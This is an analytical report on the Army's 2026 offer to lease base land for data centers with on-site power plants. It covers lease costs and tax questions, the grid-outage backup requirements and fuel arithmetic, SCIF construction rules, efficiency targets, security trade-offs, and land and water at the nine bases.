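Offices at Fort Sam Houston also became harder to rent to private firms after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the Army restricted access to the base. A data center needs fewer daily visitors than an office building, but its customers still have to get staff and equipment through the gate.

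At Picatinny, the Army had no guaranteed minimum payment and no right to end the leases early for its own convenience, so it couldn't do much about the slow progress. At Fort Bliss, it could end the lease because the terms allowed it to do so if the tenant failed to develop the land. Construction deadlines and a minimum rent would be the two most useful terms to find in the November leases.

Even the successes are hard to measure, because GAO found that the services weren't regularly tracking what the leases cost to run. At Hill, all of the $2.5 million the Air Force had received by 2010 went to administrative costs. GAO was still asking for better figures a year later in *Federal Real Property* (2012), this time from civilian agencies as well.

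### Does it really cost taxpayers nothing?

The Army's March promise of "no upfront cost to taxpayers" looks sound for construction. The Congressional Research Service notes that in these leases the Defense Department doesn't invest in the project or guarantee the developer any revenue.

Leasing still costs the government money, some of it early. Federal employees have to run the competition, negotiate the lease and supervise the site. Congress lets the Army spend rent on arranging and managing leases, but not on the pay of government staff. If the Army later needs the land, it may have to buy out the tenant or move its own activities elsewhere. GAO found that some leases covered property the military was already using or might need.

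The biggest long-run risk is that the Army becomes the main customer, as it did at Fort Sam Houston. Congress later limited this risk, and since 2011 the Army has not been able to use one of these leases to commit to paying more than $500,000 a year. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 0.7 megawatts of continuous power, a trivial share of a large plant's output. But the Army can sign a separate contract to buy power, and the Congressional Research Service lists such contracts among the things a lease can support. Checking the promise in ten years will therefore require looking at those contracts as well as the lease.

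The charge that the leases subsidize developers is harder to settle. The law requires rent of at least fair market value, but the Army decides what that value is, and GAO found cases in which it wasn't clear how the services had made sure they received it. When a developer pays rent in work, such as a new roof or road, someone also has to estimate what that work is worth. Competition among several serious bidders for the same parcel would be the best check on both estimates, but at a base with only one bidder, the Army has to rely on the appraisal.

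A developer also takes on duties that an ordinary landlord wouldn't impose, such as providing backup power for the base, and their cost offsets some of whatever it saves on land.

A property tax break may be a much larger subsidy than cheap rent. In the example above, free land would save the developer $600,000 a year. A 1 percent property tax on a $2 billion campus would come to $20 million a year, more than 30 times as much. If being on a base spared the developer most of that tax, the county and its schools would lose the revenue while the Army collected the rent. Discussing the January round, Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, warned DefenseScoop that a site on federal land could be exempt from local taxes, or complicate them, while needing more local infrastructure. He thought payment in kind could make the problem worse.

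Many states already give data centers tax breaks on private land, so a fair comparison is between the taxes a company would pay on the base and those it would pay just off it. The off-base amount will vary by base, and local officials can start calculating it before the Army picks any companies.

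## The power plant each bidder must build

Every developer in the November round must pay rent and build a plant that can restore power to its host base within one hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 straight days. The accounts by J News Network and Cook omit the number of megawatts the base must get, which matters just as much. Keeping a command center, a hospital and the water pumps running takes far less power than lighting every house on a large troop base.

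The U.S. Code's *Energy resilience and energy security measures on military installations* gives the defense secretary until the end of fiscal 2030 to make power for each base's critical missions available at least 99.9 percent of the time. This standard, which doesn't cover the whole base, allows almost nine hours of outage a year. According to Defense One's *The Army wants its installations to be energy islands* (2025), the Army wants 99.99 percent for its critical facilities, which allows 53 minutes a year.

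A single blackout followed by a one-hour restart would therefore miss the Army's target. Whatever the developer builds, the most important buildings will still need batteries and generators for the first hour of a blackout.

### How the requirement changed during 2026

| | January | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job of the plant | Run the data center | Sell power to the public grid | Run a data center if there is one, or sell power |
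| Minimum size | 100 megawatts behind the meter | None reported; reactors limited to 500 megawatts per unit | None reported |
| Outages that count | No duty to the base reported | Those longer than four hours | Any grid failure, as reported |
| Time to restore the base's power | No duty reported | Not stated; in effect up to four hours | One hour |
| How long the supply must last | No duty reported | At least 14 days | At least 14 days |

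"Behind the meter" power is electricity that a customer generates and uses on its own site, without passing it through the public grid. In January the Army wanted at least 100 megawatts of it, plus a plan to supply the whole data center within five years of signing the lease, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm that follows government contracts. Bidders also had to explain how they would avoid interruptions to the data center's power, but not to the base's.

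In June the Army wanted plants that could run "islanded", with the plant and the base operating together as a small power system cut off from the public grid. It counted only outages longer than four hours, which excluded most ordinary ones. Since nobody can tell in the first few minutes how long a blackout will last, a developer could reasonably plan on having four hours to start running this way.

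The November developer has one hour. In four hours, an operator can call in staff and warm up a steam turbine. To meet a one-hour limit, the plant must already be running or be able to start fast, with the right staff or automatic controls in place at all hours.

### Fourteen days or ninety

The military has long used two weeks as a planning figure for running without the grid. Microgrid Knowledge's *Navy Sets Two-Week Off-Grid Goals for Key Installations* describes a Navy plan for key facilities to be able to run without the grid for at least that long by September 2025, and a similar policy the Army already had. In its *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* budget papers, the Department of Defense also treats 14 days as an existing minimum for an Army Reserve center in California that had no power source of its own.

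Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since raised the figure to 90 days. He announced the change on September 30, 2026, seven weeks before the date on the Army's solicitation, as part of an initiative called FORTRESS. According to *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026), the initiative will require most US bases to be able to run for three months without outside supplies. The rule covers fuel, water and communications as well as electricity.

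In mid-October, the Pentagon was still assessing about 500 installations and had announced no deadline for the full standard, according to Kumar (2026), in *Pentagon Launches FORTRESS Initiative to Make Major U.S. Bases Self-Sufficient*. Lin (2026), in *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid*, describes the standard as an order to plan, which requires less than an order to be ready. Cook adds that the cost is unclear and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called some of the goals "extremely ambitious".

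The Army hasn't explained why it kept 14 days in November. It may have copied the June terms without waiting for the new FORTRESS office, or it may expect to cover the other 76 days another way. Fourteen days is also only the minimum, and a plant that can still get fuel on day 14 can usually run on day 15.

The difference between 14 and 90 days matters more for some fuels than for others. A gas plant with a working pipeline could run for 90 days about as easily as for 14. A plant that relies on stored diesel would need a tank more than six times as big. The change makes little difference for a reactor, which typically runs for a year or more between refuelings.

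A lease signed in 2027 or 2028 could run past 2050, and the Pentagon will probably start enforcing some version of the 90-day rule before then. Bidders have until January 6 to ask whether the Army could raise the 14-day requirement during the lease and who would pay for the extra tanks if it did.

### What happens when the grid fails

A hypothetical Army base draws 50 megawatts and sits next to a 500-megawatt gas plant and a 400-megawatt data center. On a normal day, the base buys its power from the local utility, the plant powers the data center, and the developer sells any leftover power.

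When the public grid goes down, the plant and the base must first disconnect from it. Sensors detect that the voltage or frequency has left its normal range, and circuit breakers open within a fraction of a second. If a breaker fails to open, the plant will feed power into the dead grid, which can overload the plant and endanger crews working on the lines.

The plant can easily shut down at this moment too. A generator that suddenly loses most of its customers speeds up, and its safety systems may stop it. The data center could help by continuing to draw power, but it might switch to its own batteries as soon as the voltage dips. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to do this almost simultaneously.

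If the plant has stopped, operators must restart it without outside power, which engineers call a black start. A large gas plant needs electricity for its controls, pumps, fans and starting motors before it can produce any. A battery or a small diesel generator supplies this first power, and the restart fails if the battery is flat or the diesel won't start. Small turbines derived from jet engines can reach full power in about ten minutes. A large plant that also uses its exhaust heat to make steam can take several hours from cold, although its gas turbines can usually start sooner without the steam turbine.

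Practice makes a big difference in restoring power. Congress requires black start exercises, in which the military cuts off a base's outside energy and tests whether the base can still carry out its critical missions. An Army official told Defense One that after Hurricane Helene in 2024, two bases that had completed such an exercise were "up within an hour", while one that hadn't took days. Three bases are only anecdotal evidence, and the exercises the official described use standby generators rather than a commercial power station. But they show that a base can recover within an hour and that having the equipment isn't enough.

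The operators then reconnect the base one block of buildings at a time, starting with the most essential. When power returns after an outage of a few hours, every refrigerator, heater and air conditioner starts at once, and a neighborhood may briefly draw twice its usual load. If the operators connect too much at once, the plant slows down, shuts off and has to start again.

A storm that knocks out the public grid may also bring down the base's own poles, and a working plant can't send power through a broken line. Exercises may miss some of these problems because the U.S. Code lets the military leave housing areas out of them.

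The plant now has to keep running for two weeks, and its gas supply may also be disrupted. Some pipeline compressors run on electricity, and so do many of the wells and processing plants that feed the pipelines. During the February 2021 freeze in Texas, where Fort Hood is located, gas equipment froze and power cuts shut down more of it, which left power stations with less fuel and caused further power cuts. Many power plants also buy cheaper pipeline service that the pipeline company can interrupt in cold weather, when homes need the gas for heating.

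The Army can do little about equipment outside its fence. According to a Department of Defense document, bases depend on infrastructure that the department doesn't own and has limited authority to improve. Santos (2026) adds in *The Hidden Security Challenge* that states have a growing influence over the grid but don't systematically consider military needs in their energy policies. The best protection is a second fuel on the site, usually diesel, for turbines that can burn either fuel.

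When the public grid returns, operators must match the plant's voltage, frequency and alternating-current timing to the grid's before they close the breaker. A bad match can wreck a generator. Reconnecting too early is also risky, because a grid that has just restarted may collapse again. The safest choice may be to keep running the plant disconnected from the grid for a few more hours, as long as there is fuel.

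### How much fuel, and how many batteries

The invented base needs this much electricity to get through 14 days:

50 megawatts × 24 hours × 14 days = 16,800 megawatt-hours

A 500-megawatt plant produces that much in about 34 hours:

16,800 megawatt-hours ÷ 500 megawatts = 33.6 hours

The 34-hour figure shows that a plant built for a data center has far more capacity than the base needs. The plant would still have to run for the full two weeks, because the base needs 50 megawatts at every moment and there's nowhere to store the surplus from running at full power. Its ability to back up the base depends on starting quickly and getting fuel, and hardly at all on its size.

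A plant can also be too large for the base. Many large gas turbines can't run steadily below about a third of their full output, so a plant with a single 500-megawatt unit would have trouble supplying only a 50-megawatt base. Several small units would work better. With three 25-megawatt turbines, any two could power the base while the third was out of service, and a fourth would help meet the surge in demand when buildings come back on. A developer who proposes only a power plant could therefore meet the Army's requirement at this base with 75 or 100 megawatts.

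Batteries work well for the first hour of an outage but are impractical for two weeks. At $250 per kilowatt-hour installed, a battery that could power the hypothetical base for an hour would cost about $12.5 million, and one that could power it for 14 days would cost $4.2 billion. The Edwards Sanborn solar project in California, partly on land leased from Edwards Air Force Base, has one of the largest groups of batteries in the country, at about 3,300 megawatt-hours. The hypothetical base would need about five times that capacity to run for 14 days.

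Stored fuel is much cheaper. A simple gas turbine burning diesel would need about 1.2 million gallons to produce 16,800 megawatt-hours. That is about ten tanker truckloads a day for two weeks, or one medium-sized tank of the kind found at fuel terminals. At $4 a gallon, the fuel would cost about $5 million.

| What the stored diesel has to run | Electricity needed | Diesel needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base alone, 14 days | 16,800 megawatt-hours | 1.2 million gallons |
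| Base alone, 90 days | 108,000 megawatt-hours | 7.9 million gallons |
| Base and data center, 14 days | 151,200 megawatt-hours | 11 million gallons |

If the developer stored only enough diesel for the base and the data center stayed on, the data center would use up the fuel in less than two days. The lease therefore needs to specify who gets cut off first, and when. The Army will presumably insist on priority for the base. A cloud company paying for uninterrupted service would want to know those terms before signing, particularly if its customers include other parts of the military.

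### Which kinds of plant could do it

The Army has told bidders that it will consider gas turbines, fuel cells, hydrogen systems, advanced nuclear reactors, batteries, and solar panels paired with a source that can run on demand. J News Network's list doesn't include geothermal power, which the Army accepted in June, but the wording suggests that the list isn't complete. In June the Army listed solar without mentioning a backup source. The November wording probably only clarifies that solar needs one, since a solar plant without backup could never have met the 14-day requirement at night.

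The table gives approximate US figures from around 2025. Demand from AI companies has grown since, so it is safer to treat the turbine prices and waiting times as minimums until a manufacturer gives a written quote.

| Technology | Time from order to operation | Cost to build | Carbon dioxide at the plant, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 2 to 3 years for small units; 5 years or more for large ones | $1,200 to $3,000 per kilowatt | 350 to 550 kilograms |
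| Fuel cells running on natural gas | Several months to 2 years | $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt | 300 to 400 kilograms |
| Hydrogen in turbines or fuel cells | As above, plus time to arrange a hydrogen supply | As above, plus storage | None |
| Advanced reactors | Early 2030s for most commercial projects | $10,000 per kilowatt or more for early units | None |
| Batteries | 1 to 2 years | $200 to $300 per kilowatt-hour stored | None, apart from the power that charges them |
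| Solar with backup | 1 to 3 years, or longer if the backup takes longer | $1,200 to $1,600 per kilowatt, plus the backup | None from the panels |

Gas turbines fit the Army's terms best. They start quickly, they can burn diesel if the pipeline fails, and banks understand them. But buyers face a long wait for large ones. If the Army picks a developer in spring 2027, the developer orders a large turbine the same day, and delivery takes five years, the plant would start up in 2032, well after Congress's deadline of fiscal 2030. Few developers would risk ordering before they had a lease, so the real date could be later. A bidder that has already reserved turbines for another project, or that can use small ones, has a large advantage.

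Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They are delivered faster and produce very little smog-forming pollution, but they cost more than most turbines and still emit carbon dioxide. The kind that most data center developers buy runs at high temperatures and can take many hours to heat up from cold. To meet the one-hour limit, it would have to keep running through the grid failure or have a battery or engine beside it.

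Hydrogen is an expensive fuel. At $5 a kilogram, the hydrogen needed to generate one megawatt-hour of electricity costs about $300. The natural gas needed costs about $30, at $4 per million British thermal units (a measure of heat). Most hydrogen is made from natural gas, and making it that way emits about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of hydrogen. Generating electricity from this hydrogen therefore emits more overall than burning the gas directly in an efficient turbine.

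In a sunny place, the invented base would need about 200 megawatts of solar panels, on 1,000 acres or more, to average 50 megawatts over a year. The backup would still have to be big enough to power the base alone through a week of winter cloud. On other days the panels would save fuel, which could matter a great deal in a 90-day outage.

A reactor would suit the 90-day rule best, but it would also delay the start of the project the most. It may not meet the one-hour limit on its own, because a reactor that shuts down in a grid failure can take many hours to restart. At least one developer in the June round still proposed nuclear power, according to Patel. A developer could also start with gas and add a reactor later, as planned at the Energy Department's Savannah River Site.

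Nearly all of a plant's emissions would come from generating the power it sells day to day. An efficient 500-megawatt gas plant running all year would emit about 1.6 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as 350,000 cars. Supplying the hypothetical base through a two-week blackout would add less than 10,000 tons. The air permit will also depend mostly on how the plant runs on ordinary days.

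### The Army's own microreactors are a separate program

Fort Bragg and Fort Hood are also due to get small nuclear reactors under the Army's Janus program, which began in October 2025 and is separate from the November offer. In August 2026 the Army chose Antares Nuclear for Fort Bragg, General Atomics for Fort Hood, and three other companies for Fort Campbell in Kentucky, Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Drum in New York. The Army wants the first reactor running by September 2028 and more than 20 eventually, according to Skinner (2026), in *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages*.

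Unlike the November offer, Janus comes with public money. The Army plans to spend $2 billion at the five bases, an average of $400 million each, although private companies will own and run the reactors, according to Seattle DJC's *Army to spend $2B to build nuclear microreactors at 5 bases* (2026).

Microreactors usually produce no more than about 20 megawatts, and many designs produce only a few. A microreactor could keep the most important buildings at Fort Bragg running but couldn't power a large data center. The Army hasn't announced that a Janus reactor would reduce a developer's duty at either base, and a bidder shouldn't assume it will. The reactor and the developer's plant would also have to work together in a blackout, so their operators would need to agree on whose controls are in charge of the base's lines.

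### Does making its own power protect local electricity bills?

The Army's offer is politically appealing in large part because the data centers are not supposed to raise anyone's electricity bill. In the spring, Col. John Oliver told Myers that proposals for the earlier data center round had to include a plan for getting power without drawing on the local grid.

Bidders must generate their own power, but none of the published terms of the November offer forbids a grid connection. A ban would make little sense, because a plant without a data center has to sell its electricity to someone. The base could buy some under a separate contract, but an ammunition depot can't use the output of a large power station. The U.S. Army left the June developers to find buyers for the power they sent to the public grid, and the November developers will probably have to do the same, at least where there's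 no data center.

Where a developer can sell surplus power depends on the state. At Fort Hood, a developer could sell it into the competitive Texas market. At Fort Bragg or Fort Rucker, the local utility may be the only likely buyer and can offer a low price. In either case, the extra power could lower local prices slightly if the lines can carry it.

Backup power is the more difficult part. Power plants break down and need maintenance. If the hypothetical 500-megawatt plant has two 250-megawatt units and one fails, the 400-megawatt data center is short 150 megawatts. If the data center has a grid connection, its operator will want to take that power from the local utility, quite possibly on the hottest afternoon of the year, when other customers need it too.

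The utility would have to keep enough generation and line capacity ready for that afternoon, even if the data center used it for only a few days a year. Utilities can charge a standby fee for this. If the fee doesn't cover the full cost, other customers pay the difference. The developer could avoid the problem by building a spare unit or agreeing to shut down its computers when its own plant fails. Both options cost money, so a grid connection with a low standby rate would be tempting.

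An efficient 500-megawatt gas plant running at full output burns about 80 million cubic feet of gas a day, as much as more than 400,000 homes use on average. That is less than 0.1 percent of US consumption, and nine such plants would use less than 1 percent, so the Army's projects alone would hardly affect the national price. Hundreds of data centers with their own gas plants could raise it. Even a single plant could raise prices in an area where the pipelines are already full in winter, and households there would pay more for both heating and electricity from other gas plants.

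Developers and utilities are also competing for the same turbines and transformers. When a developer buys a turbine for a base, a utility that needs one to replace an old plant may have to pay more or wait longer.

Self-supply removes the biggest direct risk, which is that a utility builds power stations and lines for a new data center and spreads the cost over everyone's bills. Darrell West, who studies data centers at the Brookings Institution, told Myers that a new energy source is a real help when it doesn't compete with what the community needs. By mid-June 2026 the House had almost unanimously passed a Ratepayer Protection Act aimed at data center energy costs, according to Executive Gov, though a bill must also pass the Senate to become law.

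For a particular base, the most useful document will be the agreement between the developer and the local utility. It should show how much power the campus can take from the grid, what it pays to have that power on standby, who pays for new lines, and whether the utility can cut it off in a shortage. A campus that can draw its full 400 megawatts at any time has much the same claim on grid capacity as any other data center.

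## The data centers the Army wants and who would use them

According to J News Network's account of the solicitation, the Army would prefer that developers build campuses for Top Secret computing beside their power plants, but would accept commercial data centers for AI. The Top Secret campuses should be "hardened", physically isolated and built to ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms and buildings for highly classified information. The commercial centers should be hyperscale, the very large size that cloud companies and AI developers build, and should use little electricity for anything except computing.

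The ranking depends on J News Network's account. Cook and Wilkins describe the data centers only as commercial, and the passage of the notice that Wilkins quotes uses the same word. Both descriptions can be right, because a private company can own and run a building full of classified computers. A bidder should check the wording in the solicitation before designing anything, because "hardened" could mean a stronger fence or protection against explosions and electromagnetic pulses, and "isolated" could refer to the buildings, their networks or both.

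### What ICD 705 requires of a building

ICD 705 protects "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that the government limits to people it has approved for that subject. The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows people to store, process or discuss this information only in a facility (a SCIF) that an intelligence agency has accredited. Plenty of Top Secret material doesn't need a SCIF, so the Army is asking for a building that could hold the most closely guarded kind.

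A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) often looks like an ordinary office with heavy doors, unusual locks and no cellphones, according to Fisher's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The expensive parts are in the walls, ceilings, ducts and alarms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) advises builders to settle their security plans with the accrediting official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. This is difficult for a bidder who has 60 days to prepare and may not know which agency would accredit the campus.

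The rules became stricter in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) explains that builders now have to put radio shielding into the structure itself. They also have to take measures known as TEMPEST, which stop spies from reconstructing data from a computer's stray electrical signals, sounds or vibrations. Fisher says existing SCIFs have until the end of 2028 to comply, while Stolley and colleagues say four to five years, depending on the agency. A new campus would have to comply from the day it opened. Building an ordinary data center and converting it later would be a poor plan, since Stolley and colleagues warn that a retrofit can cost more than a complete rebuild.

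An AI data center is hard to shield because many power cables, cooling pipes and data lines pass through its walls, and any opening can leak signals. A large guarded site helps because signals fade with distance. Dahms and Cartagena, writing for the Society of American Military Engineers, describe how officials consider a site's outer layers of security when they balance protection against cost. A data center on a base could therefore need less shielding than one beside a public road.

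### What it would add to the cost

Fisher puts the cost of ICD 705 space at several times that of an ordinary office. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. That is a lot for an office but not for an AI data center, where the computers cost far more than the rooms. The 830 Nvidia cabinets that 100 megawatts can run would fit into about 50,000 square feet, at 60 square feet each. At roughly $3 million a cabinet:

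50,000 square feet × $1,000 = $50 million for the secure rooms

830 cabinets × $3 million ≈ $2.5 billion for the computers

Even at five times the top of Area Development's range, a shielded computer hall would cost $250 million, a tenth as much as the computers.

Delay could be more expensive. Accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Stolley and colleagues, and may take longer as demand rises. If the computers have a useful life of five years, they lose about $500 million in value each year they sit idle. A tenant would want to install them as late as possible and to have a firm accreditation date before ordering them.

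### Who could rent a Top Secret campus

A company can get a SCIF accredited only if a government agency sponsors the facility for classified work. The likely tenants are therefore intelligence agencies, military commands, defense contractors and the cloud companies that already serve them. An ordinary AI company would gain little from the shielding and would have to accept the restrictions on staff, visitors and equipment.

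Agencies can share SCIFs, which widens the market a little. Under ICD 705, one accredited without a waiver must be available to other intelligence agencies. But Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that requirements still vary between agencies, so a developer can't assume that a building designed for one will suit another.

Some contractors may also look for new space because of the 2025 rules, since their old buildings can't accommodate the shielding. Most need offices and laboratories near their staff, though, and would have little use for a computer hall at a remote depot. Fort Bragg and Joint Base Lewis-McChord look more promising for classified work than Sierra Army Depot, because both have large military populations from which to recruit cleared staff.

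The bigger problem is that the Army wants a building for government customers but doesn't promise that the government will rent it. A lender would be reluctant to finance a Top Secret campus unless an agency or an established government cloud supplier had already signed up. The few companies with classified cloud contracts therefore have a large advantage, and ordinary commercial centers are the more likely result at most of the bases, despite the Army's ranking.

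A developer could also build both kinds on one site. Col. John Oliver told Myers in June that the Army's longer-term plan was a campus with a commercial side, a classified military side and a power plant. Rent from the commercial side could cover the project's costs until the classified side was accredited.

### The efficiency target

For the commercial centers, the Army has set a target for power usage effectiveness, or PUE, of 1.15 or less. PUE is a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. The ideal is 1.0, and the rest goes mostly to cooling and to losses in the electrical equipment. For 100 megawatts of computing:

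100 megawatts × 1.15 = 115 megawatts in total

100 megawatts × 1.5 = 150 megawatts in total

The 35-megawatt difference would supply about 29,000 homes. A developer building its own gas plant at $2,000 per kilowatt would save $70 million on the plant alone, so most bidders would want an efficient building even if none were required.

The target is stricter than the industry average but ordinary for a new hyperscale center. The Uptime Institute's 2025 survey of data center operators found an average of about 1.54, which includes many older and smaller sites. Amazon reported 1.15 across its data centers for 2024, and Google reported 1.09.

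A new campus could still miss the target in its early years, because some of the cooling and electrical equipment runs even when few computers are in use. Suppose a center's overhead is a constant 10 megawatts plus 5 percent of what the computers draw. With 100 megawatts of computing, its PUE is 1.15. With only 30 megawatts, the overhead is still 11.5 megawatts, so the PUE rises to 1.38. The lease should specify whether the Army will measure a full building over a whole year or hold a developer to 1.15 from the first day.

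PUE also doesn't measure how efficient the chips are, so a center full of outdated chips can score as well as one with the newest. Operators can lower their PUE by evaporating water for cooling, but this makes it harder to meet the Army's water requirement. PUE is also an average, and on a hot afternoon in Texas or Arkansas the cooling system may need twice its usual power, so the power plant has to be larger than the figure suggests.

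### How much of the computing the Army would get

The military has made different arrangements in each of its offers:

| Offer | Main users | The military's claim on the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Commercial customers | None; any use would need a separate agreement |
| Army, January 2026 (Fort Bliss and Dugway chosen in March) | Commercial customers and the Army | A share, according to press reports; no published percentage |
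| Army, November 2026 | Top Secret users if possible, otherwise AI and high-performance computing customers | None reported |

The U.S. Air Force was the most direct about who would use its data centers, telling the public that they would "primarily support commercial use". But MeriTalk reported that the government could buy services from them.

The Army's March deals are less clear. The Washington Times reported that the Army would use its dedicated portion for AI-driven weapons systems and software that supports decisions. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* also reported that the Army would be entitled to a percentage of each site's capacity. But the Army didn't mention a share in its announcement, which called the centers commercial and left the terms to negotiation. DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers* understood Army Secretary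 Dan Driscoll to suggest only that the centers "could support" the Army's AI work. The Washington Times and Bisnow are probably right that the Army wants a share, but whether it gets one, and how large, depends on leases it had not signed in March.

A share could also mean several things. The Army might get free use of working AI chips, empty space with power and cooling for its own machines, or just the right to buy capacity before other customers. These differ enormously in value. Take the invented 500-acre parcel that would rent for $600,000 a year. If an AI chip rents for $3 an hour, a year of continuous use costs about $26,000:

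$600,000 ÷ $26,280 ≈ 23 chips

A 100-megawatt center would hold about 60,000 chips. Five percent of those, or 3,000, would cost about $79 million a year at the same price. No developer would give up that much as rent for a parcel worth $600,000 a year. If the Army's share is more than a very small part of the center, it will probably consist of space or a right to buy, and taxpayers will pay for the computing under another contract.

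### The national security case

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the demand for computing in a January 9, 2026, strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wants to give three million military and civilian staff leading AI models at every level of classification, and to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in written testimony in May that the remaining question was how to extend AI across that workforce (Stanley, 2026).

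The demand is real, but it may not be very large beside the campuses on offer. Suppose that all three million people ask an AI model 100 questions a day, and that each answer takes 3 watt-hours of electricity:

3 million people × 100 questions × 3 watt-hours = 900 megawatt-hours a day

That averages 37.5 megawatts. AI agents that work for hours on a task would use far more, as would training models or analyzing drone video. But even ten times as much would be only 375 megawatts. Bisnow gives a planned size of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for Fort Bliss alone, and campuses that big need commercial customers.

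Hegseth promised to invest "substantial resources" in computing, draw on private capital and help write standards for secure data centers. The strategy doesn't mention putting them on bases. But in a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth said that Trump had ordered the department to put data centers on military land, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This overstates the July 2025 order, which left that decision to him.

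Trump came closer to asking for something like the Top Secret campuses in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write a plan for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing. He wanted the plan to include new high-security AI facilities, "subject to the availability of appropriations", but didn't specify bases. The appropriations condition implies that Congress would pay for at least some of the work, whereas the Army expects private investors to pay for its campuses.

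### Could the military buy the computing elsewhere?

The Defense Department already uses AI models that don't depend on commercial data centers on Army bases. When Hegseth spoke in January, its staff were using a government version of Google's Gemini model through a website, GenAI.mil, and he was about to add xAI's Grok. Amazon has run a cloud service for Top Secret work since 2014, and in November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for US government customers, including those with classified work.

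Classified work doesn't have to be done on a base, since Fisher counts more than ten thousand secure areas across private companies. If the government wants a data center on military land, it can build its own. The National Security Agency opened one on a National Guard base in Utah about a decade ago, at a cost of around $1.5 billion.

Buying cloud services also lets the military change suppliers and get new chips without rebuilding anything, which suits Hegseth's 30-day target. The main risk is that commercial customers take all the capacity when chips are scarce. A reserved share on a base would protect the Army from that, but so would a long-term cloud contract. The Defense Production Act also already lets the government put its orders ahead of private ones.

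A base has a clearer advantage in a long blackout. A center with its own power plant could keep the base's systems running after the public grid and outside networks failed. But those systems would have to be on the site beforehand, and a commercial center full of other companies' work wouldn't help.

The security case is therefore reasonable for a Top Secret campus, as one option among several, but weak for a purely commercial center. The argument for a commercial center is mostly that the United States needs more AI computing to stay ahead of China, which applies equally to centers on private land. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reports that Utah Governor Spencer Cox has made that argument for data centers in every state. The magazine argues that the Trump administration and technology companies are using national security to override public opposition. The best test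 of that claim would be whether a center has a signed contract for classified work or no military tenant at all.

### Does a base make the computers safer?

The fences, armed guards and open ground of a military base make it harder to break into a data center, plant a listening device or drive a truck bomb up to the building. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to help companies protect AI technology and the country's data centers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes foreign theft and manipulation as the main worries. A copy of a leading AI model fits on a few storage drives, so physical security matters even at a commercial center.

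But a data center on base land may not get the base's protection. The Air Force told bidders that it would try to move the fence so that workers could reach the site without going through base security. If that wasn't feasible, the workers would have to meet the base's security requirements. Moving the fence protects the base from the data center's workers, but the developer then has to guard its own site. A Top Secret campus would more naturally stay inside the fence, with any commercial center outside it.

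Keeping workers inside the fence instead creates a security risk for the base itself. Construction could bring thousands of people through the gates, followed by permanent staff and frequent repair crews. Base access checks mostly look for criminal records and false identities and are much less thorough than the investigation for a Top Secret clearance. A worker with no access to classified rooms could still photograph troop movements or leave a radio receiver near a headquarters.

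The owners and customers need checking too. Private equity funds often raise money from foreign pension and government investment funds. This doesn't necessarily give a foreign government any control, but a developer could sell its stake years into a lease. The government already reviews some foreign purchases near bases and requires companies with classified contracts to limit foreign influence over their business. The rules for classified contracts might not cover a purely commercial center, so its lease should let the Army block a new owner. Customers could be anywhere, because they can rent the computers over the internet.

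The power plant may be the most serious weakness. Its controls would connect a private company's network to the base's emergency electricity supply, so a hacker who broke into the network might be able to cut off that supply. The developer would also control the power and cooling for any military computers on the site. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. To comply at a base, the Army would need the right to take over the equipment if the developer went bankrupt or tried to shut it down in a dispute.

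Finally, putting military and commercial facilities on one base gives an enemy more reason to attack it. A single strike or act of sabotage could disable the base's backup power, a classified computing center and the services of a major AI company. Because the base is already a military target, commercial customers would take on a risk they could avoid by renting elsewhere. The Army could reduce the danger by spreading its computing over several sites and keeping copies of anything essential far from the base.

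## Land and water at the nine bases

Press reports have given parcel sizes for only three of the nine bases, and the parcels are modest for an AI campus. ServerNews lists 145 hectares (about 358 acres) at Blue Grass, 256 hectares (633 acres) at Tooele and 156 hectares (385 acres) at Fort Bragg. The three parcels total about 1,376 acres, slightly less than the 1,384 acres the Army picked Carlyle to develop at Fort Bliss.

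Udinmwen's headline gives the total for all nine bases as "thousands of acres". That is right only if the other six bases add more than 600 acres in total, which they could easily do, since the smallest of them covers more than 13,000 acres.

The Army's water rules may limit the projects as much as the land does. Developers have to find non-potable water, pay to bring it in, and use no more than they return or offset. At a desert depot, these rules could determine how developers cool the whole campus.

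### The nine bases

For the six bases without reported parcels, the table gives conditions on the base as a whole, which may not affect the land on offer. Base sizes are approximate.

| Base | Whole base | Land on offer | Power and water | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Grass | 14,500 acres | 358 acres | 69-kilovolt line; no water supply | Ammunition storage |
| Tooele | 23,600 acres | 633 acres in three parcels | Desert valley; no wells possible on one parcel | Ammunition storage; solvent in groundwater |
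| Fort Bragg | 160,000 acres | 385 acres in three parcels | Doubtful water supply | Undeveloped forest; protected woodpecker and butterfly on the base |
| Fort Hood | 215,000 acres | Not reported | Water from a reservoir | Protected songbird; firing ranges |
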